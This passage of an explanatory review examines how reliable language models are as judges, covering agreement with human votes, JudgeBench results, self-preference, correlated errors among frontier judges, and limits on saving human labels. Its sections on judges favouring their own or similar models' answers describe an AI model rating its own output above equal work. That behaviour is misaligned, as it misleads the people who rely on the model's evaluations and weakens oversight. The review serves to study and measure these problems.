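The larger Qwen3 model did much better on LLMBar and somewhat better on Chatbot Arena, but no better on the other two sets. Its lower score on Judge's Verdict could be due to chance, since there were only 200 questions. Yang and colleagues compared each model with the next larger one in its family. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found only two reliable improvements, one on LLMBar and one on Chatbot Arena, both between the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

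### High overall accuracy, low accuracy on ambiguous answers

An overall score can also hide differences between strong judges because most of the items are easy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models mark 600 answers to very difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the verified answers provided. They tested each model with three prompts at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 versions of the judge.

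The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff took most of the correct labels from the judges themselves. If at least 90% of the judge versions agreed on an answer, they used the majority verdict as the correct label. They decided the rest by hand.

| Type of item | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 versions agreed | 429 | 100% by definition |
| At least 90% agreed | 124 | 96.5% |
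| Fewer than 90% agreed | 47 | 64.4% |

The overall 96.5% therefore largely measures how often the judges agreed with each other. A mistake they all made would count as a correct verdict. Only the 47 ambiguous items have labels that don't depend on this consensus, and they produced 1,004 of the 1,267 recorded errors.

Even 64.4% on those items may be no better than giving the same verdict every time. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 33.7% on them, and nearly all its errors were wrong answers that it accepted. The number of these errors implies that at least 31 of the 47 answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would have scored at least 66%. Gemini's very low score could come from a strong tendency to answer "correct", so it isn't evidence that Gemini's verdicts were reversed.

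GPT-OSS-120B scored highest on the ambiguous items, at 81.4%, while the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra scored 64.3%. But GPT-OSS-120B had scored far below chance on Hasan and colleagues' Turing test pairs, so a model can be among the best judges of one kind of material and still be reliably wrong about another.

Accuracy was almost the same at the default reasoning effort (96.5%) as at the low level (96.4%). More detailed prompts mainly changed which mistakes the judges made. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest, while overall accuracy stayed within one percentage point.

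### Why can agreement with people level off?

Human votes limit the score that even a perfect judge can reach. Suppose that every pair has one better answer, that a judge picks it with probability p and that each person picks it with probability q. If their errors are independent, the judge agrees with a person at this rate:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Two people agree at the rate q² + (1 − q)². On MT-Bench this was 81% without ties, which gives a q of about 0.89. The formula then gives these results for judges of different accuracy:

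| Judge's accuracy | Agreement with a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 85% |
| 100% | 89% |

A judge that makes no mistakes would agree with people only 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues found a similar limit directly in their data, where the majority vote agreed with individual experts about 90% of the time. GPT-4 had already reached 85% in 2023, and Norman and colleagues' best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no better in 2026, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the two studies treated ties and contradictory verdicts differently.

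This limit doesn't explain why the newer judge didn't get closer to 89%. One possibility is that people's errors aren't random, so a more accurate judge could agree with them less. Imagine 100 pairs of answers. In 10 of them, most people prefer the worse answer because it is longer or more engaging, and in the other 90 they prefer the better one. A judge that always chose the better answer would match the majority on only 90 pairs, while one that shared people's bias would match it on all 100.

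When a judge disagrees with people, the judge may therefore sometimes be right. When an expert's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts called its judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 was right, because a persuasive explanation may sometimes have swayed them.

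People may also disagree because they want different things from an answer. A more capable model may detect more in an answer, but that doesn't reveal how much a particular person cares about brevity, or how many omissions make an answer only partly correct. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's other experiments, people agreed less about how toxic a sentence was than about how positive or negative it was, and the model judges' ratings were also further from people's on toxicity.

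Yang and colleagues compared the best judge with human annotators on two of their test sets. On Judge's Verdict, the best judge had a kappa of 0.620 and people had 0.562, so human disagreement could well explain why larger models brought no improvement there. On PandaLM, the best judge had 0.753 and people had 0.920, which left the judges plenty of room to improve. Noisy human labels therefore can't explain why Qwen3-32B did no better on that set than a model with one-twentieth of its parameters.

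## When the judge resembles the author: hard questions, self-preference and shared errors

Human votes are a poor standard on hard questions because people also get them wrong. Researchers can use questions with known answers, but judging is still difficult when the text comes from a model about as capable as the judge. The judge may be unable to work out the right answer, or it may accept the other model's mistakes because it would make the same ones.

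### Right and wrong answers from one model

For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) took exam, reasoning, mathematics and programming questions that a program can mark. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. For each of these, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. To avoid pairs in which the "wrong" answer was merely badly formatted, they also had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers and dropped those on which it disagreed with the program. This left 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

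GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair, so a judge can't pick the correct one by recognising a better author's style or by preferring its own writing. The following judges all had the same prompt, with instructions to write their own answer before comparing the two.

| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
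| o3-mini, low effort | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% |
| o1-preview | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 76.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 80.9% |

With a plainer prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. But they showed each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as wrong, so a judge that tossed a coin each time would score only 25%. A judge would score 50% if it picked an answer at random and kept to it in both orders. GPT-4o may therefore have had some ability to find the right answer but lost many points by contradicting itself. PandaLM, a judge trained on preference data, scored 13.1%, but this doesn't necessarily mean it tended to prefer the wrong answer, because a judge that always chose the first answer shown would score zero.

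The last five rows of the table are reasoning models, and o3-mini judged 36 more pairs correctly at high effort than at low effort. Extra effort made almost no difference in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, but their judges were given the verified answers. On JudgeBench, the judge has to work out the answer itself, so more reasoning helps.

*Tampered ML* (2026) found a similar pattern when models judged which of two machine-learning research proposals had the sounder methodology. Every model with adjustable effort became more accurate as it used more tokens, although the gains shrank at the high end. But using more tokens didn't make up for a weaker model. Claude Opus 5 at its lowest effort matched or beat most other models at their best settings.

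Tan and colleagues also made 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see whether a judge does worse on its own answers.

| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude led GPT-4o by 7.7 points on pairs of answers GPT-4o wrote and trailed it by 9.1 points on pairs Claude wrote. If both models lose the same amount when they judge their own pairs, that loss is half the sum of the two gaps, or about eight points. Without it, the two would judge about equally well, so Claude's lead on the main set may exist only because GPT-4o wrote the answers. This estimate is rough because the two sets contain different mixes of subjects.

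Small judges have improved since 2024, at least those trained specifically to score answers. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) tested open models on a large sample of JudgeBench in October 2026. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.4%, compared with 62.3% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size in Tan and colleagues' test. The two tests used somewhat different items, and the earlier one had stricter scoring. The stricter scoring can't explain much of the gap, because a reward model scores each answer separately and the order of the answers hardly affects its results.

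General-purpose models did much worse in Nandakishore's test. Qwen3-8B scored 61.1% and Qwen3-32B 61.5%, although the larger model was nine points better on RewardBench. Both had to reply within 64 tokens, which left almost no room to reason, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the strongest reasoning models of 2026 could judge these pairs.

#### Consistent but wrong

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured, without using correct labels, how hard it is to compare similar answers. Their judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions, taking every pair in both orders. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard version, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to keep a stable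 preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. People also found the hard version more difficult, with twenty researchers averaging 10.4 minutes per comparison, against 7.3 on the easy version.

Feng and colleagues use consistency as a substitute for accuracy. Across thirteen models, their measure of order effects had a rank correlation of 0.80 with results on LLMBar. But CLM-v0.1-8B, a model that compares numerical representations of the answers, is a clear exception in Nandakishore's results. It changed its verdict when the answers were reordered on only 0.02% of comparisons, but its accuracy on JudgeBench was 47.5%, no better than chance. Qwen3-8B changed its verdict on 22% of comparisons and was far more accurate.

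### Does a model judge well what it can answer?

Tan and colleagues had four models judge pairs of answers and also solve the underlying questions. Overall, the two scores were close: Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6%. All four models were better at judging than solving in mathematics but worse in coding, where Claude solved 88.1% of the problems and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly.

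Guessing works better when there are only two answers, so equal percentages don't mean equal ability. If GPT-4o had judged correctly whenever it could solve the question and guessed at random in each order when it could not, it would have scored about 66%, nine points more than it did. The other three models fall short of the same benchmark by 8 to 11 points. The models seem to have misjudged answers to some questions they could solve, as GPT-4 did with sums in 2023.

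*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined the link between solving questions and judging answers because earlier findings conflicted. Tan and colleagues had reported that the two abilities were highly correlated, while a 2025 paper by Zeng and co-workers (not the LLMBar paper) argued that they don't necessarily go together. Both had compared overall scores, whereas Lin and colleagues also compared performance question by question. Three weaker models answered questions from 21 tasks. Eleven mostly stronger models marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and also answered the questions themselves.

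The judges seemed much better on questions they could answer themselves. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 90.8% on the questions it had answered correctly and 35.3% on the rest. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

A judge with no skill could produce this gap. If it accepted every answer, its F1 would be 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of answers that are correct. The weaker models presumably also did better on the questions that the judge could answer. If they got 80% of those right and 20% of the others, a judge that accepted everything would score 89% and 33%, almost the same as Gemini. The judges did accept too many answers. The share of MMLU-Pro answers that Mistral Large 2 marked as correct was 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

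Lin and colleagues therefore calculated the partial correlation between answering a question correctly and correctly judging another answer to it, after removing the linear effect of whether the answer under review was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and it never exceeded 0.5. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding. Models that answer more questions correctly tend to be better judges overall, but knowing the answer to a particular question helps only modestly in judging someone else's answer to it.

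The partial correlation may understate how much knowing the solution helps a judge, because it averages over correct and wrong answers. A judge that accepts most answers will usually be right about a correct one whether or not it knows the solution, so its knowledge matters mainly when the answer is wrong. But Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% on wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that they had answered correctly themselves.

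When Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, the partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average. Some of this increase is automatic, because a judge that marks by its own answer will be right whenever that answer is right. A judge's performance on MMLU-Pro improved only if it could answer more than half of the questions. The method also fails when the judge and the author make the same mistake, because the judge will accept it.

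### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above output of equal quality from others. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether this tendency depends on a model's ability to recognise its own writing. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by people and the other models, and had to pick which one it had written and, separately, which was better.

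GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 all recognised their own summaries more often than chance, with GPT-4 reaching 73.5% accuracy, and they tended to prefer those summaries. To test whether recognition causes preference, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both exceeded 90% accuracy, and their preference for their own summaries grew roughly in proportion to how well they recognised them.

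This is better evidence of causation than a correlation across models without this training, because the researchers changed one ability and the preference changed with it. But the training rewarded a model for picking its own text, and the model may have learned to do that whenever it is given two summaries, whatever the question. That would raise both the recognition and preference scores without showing that an ordinary model prefers a summary because it recognises the author.

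#### When the judge is right to prefer itself

A judge may prefer its own summary because that summary is better, but this is hard to tell because a summary has no correct answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) addressed this by using mathematics, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. A judge's preference for its own answer is justified when that answer is correct and the other is wrong, and harmful when the reverse is true.

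The study found that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, largely because those answers were right. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them anyway. An invented example shows how both can be true. A stronger and a weaker model each compare their own answers with another model's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two answers is correct each time.

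| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer correct | 80 | 40 |
| Prefers its own correct answer | 78 of 80 | 34 of 40 |
| Prefers its own wrong answer | 8 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Prefers its own answer overall | 86% | 49% |
| Accuracy as a judge | 90% | 79% |

The strong model picks its own answer far more often than the weak model does, but it is still the better judge overall, with 8 harmful verdicts to the weak model's 15. Its verdicts are less reliable than the weak model's when its own answer is wrong, since it picks that wrong answer 40% of the time, compared with 25% for the weak model. This is probably because the questions a strong model gets wrong are the hardest ones, so its errors are also the hardest to notice. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

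#### Checks on newer judges

By late 2026, the best judge in Desai and colleagues' study could nearly always tell which of the three largest developers had made the model that wrote a text, but could almost never tell which recent version it was. If recognition leads to preference, newer judges might favour all of their developer's models. Three benchmarks from 2026 provide some evidence that any such effect is small.

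*FaithfulBench* (2026) scored AI models' advice to religious users. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave its own advice an average score of 0.119, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 0.087. Gemini also scored GPT-5.6 Terra, which neither judge's developer had made, slightly higher than Opus did (0.358 against 0.345). Relative to that baseline difference, Gemini favoured itself by about 0.02, and Opus favoured Claude Sonnet 5, from its own family, by about the same amount. Both judges scored Gemini's advice far below the other two models', so the preference didn't affect its rank.

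In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, three judges graded the same 1,000 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge, third with GPT-5.4 and fifth with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. A bias toward models from the judge's own family would have produced the opposite pattern.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared GPT, Claude and Gemini judges with legal experts. Each judge agreed least with the experts when it graded models from its own developer, and the paper interprets this as evidence that judges are not lenient towards their own family. But leniency would also lower agreement, because the judge would pass work that the experts failed. A kappa score doesn't show whether the judge was more lenient or stricter than the experts when they disagreed.

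These judges graded work against set criteria, which leaves less room for taste than choosing the better of two summaries. The results suggest that the problem is small when the judge has definite criteria to check, which is consistent with the 2024 finding.

### Shared errors

A judge that makes the same mistakes as another model can favour it without recognising it. Researchers have measured this similarity in several ways, and an invented example helps show how the measures differ. Two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. In one case, their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. In the other, they tend to fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong option.

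| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only one right | 32 | 16 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3 | 9 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7 | 3 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 33% | 75% |
| Goel and colleagues' similarity κₚ | 0 | 0.45 |
| Correlation between errors | 0 | 0.50 |

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, pairs of models gave the same answer to 60% of the questions that both got wrong.

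Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted the formula for kappa:

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If each model commits fully to one option, c_obs is the share of questions on which they choose the same one. The agreement expected from models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ and independent errors is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

where k is the number of options. This adjustment matters because two accurate models must agree often simply by both being right. In the example, c_exp is 0.653 and c_obs is 0.81 when errors are shared. The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, not just their final choices.

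Now let one of the two models judge the other by comparing each answer with its own.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| Author's answers that the judge accepts | 65% | 81% |
| Author's errors that the judge catches | 93% | 55% |

The judge is equally accurate in both cases. When it resembles the author, it catches far fewer of the author's mistakes but makes up for this by wrongly rejecting fewer correct answers. It also scores an author that resembles it 16 points higher than an equally accurate author that doesn't. Goel and colleagues found that real judges also gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves.

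Both papers found that more capable models make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found this even between models with different designs and developers.

#### Frontier judges in 2026

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested whether the same is true of verdicts. Their judges had to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench 2.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Accuracy of majority vote |
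|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
| The five small models, the three above and the Gemini models | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges came from different companies, but their errors were the most strongly correlated. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of three judges with 92% accuracy would have been right 98% of the time. The actual vote was only about one percentage point more accurate than the average single judge.

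Hossain and colleagues express this loss as an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding the weaker models to all six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong judges made mostly different mistakes. But the three strongest judges alone still voted most accurately on RewardBench, because the weaker judges made many more mistakes.

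Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and each strong judge makes independent errors on 3% of the pairs. The judges would then appear 92% accurate, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.59, both close to the measured values. On the same assumptions, the correlation between strong and weak judges would be about 0.11, and Hossain and colleagues measured 0.07. Wrong labels could therefore produce a correlation this high between strong judges without a common blind spot, though this calculation doesn't show that the labels are wrong.

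Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels, which hardly changed the correlation. But they report this for the small open models, which make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels matter little. For judges with 92% accuracy, bad labels could account for most of the recorded errors. Having experts recheck the pairs that all three strong judges got "wrong" would settle the question with little work.

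Asking the same judge repeatedly adds even less than asking similar judges. Yang and colleagues took five votes at a time from Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, and its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Errors in repeated votes by the Qwen3 models had a correlation of at least 0.94. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) separates a judge's errors into variance, which repeated judgments average out, and bias, which they don't. More computation steadily reduced the variance, but some bias remained, plausibly including self-preference and position bias.

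### How many human labels can a judge save?

Evaluation teams can have people label a sample of a model's answers and a judge label the rest, then use the sample to estimate how often the judge is wrong in each direction and correct for it. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

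The simplest case assumes that every answer is right or wrong, that human labels are always correct, and that the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict. It also assumes a random sample and free, unlimited judge verdicts. "No more accurate" means that the judge's share of correct verdicts is at most a, the model's share of correct answers. The judge's verdicts also must not be reversed, since flipping them would then produce a better judge.

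Let r be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With the best correction, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls to a fraction 1 − r² of the original number. Under the assumptions above, r² can't exceed (2a − 1)/(2a), and so

labels needed / original number ≥ 1/(2a)

Since a can't exceed 1, this fraction is at least half. For a model with 80% accuracy it is 62.5%, so a team that would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs at least 625. The team can get down to 625 only with a judge that catches every wrong answer and whose only mistakes are rejecting correct ones.

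A judge saves fewer labels when it shares the author's errors. The two judges in the earlier example were both about 83% accurate, slightly above the 80% at which the limit applies. The one with independent errors would reduce the number of labels needed from 1,000 to about 620, and the one that shared the author's errors would reduce it to about 790.

A judge clearly stronger than the model it evaluates can save many more labels. If it graded 95% of the correct answers and 95% of the incorrect ones accurately, it would reduce the 1,000 labels to about 270. Teams can often find such a judge for an older or smaller model, but when they evaluate the most capable model available, they may have nothing better than that model itself or a close rival.
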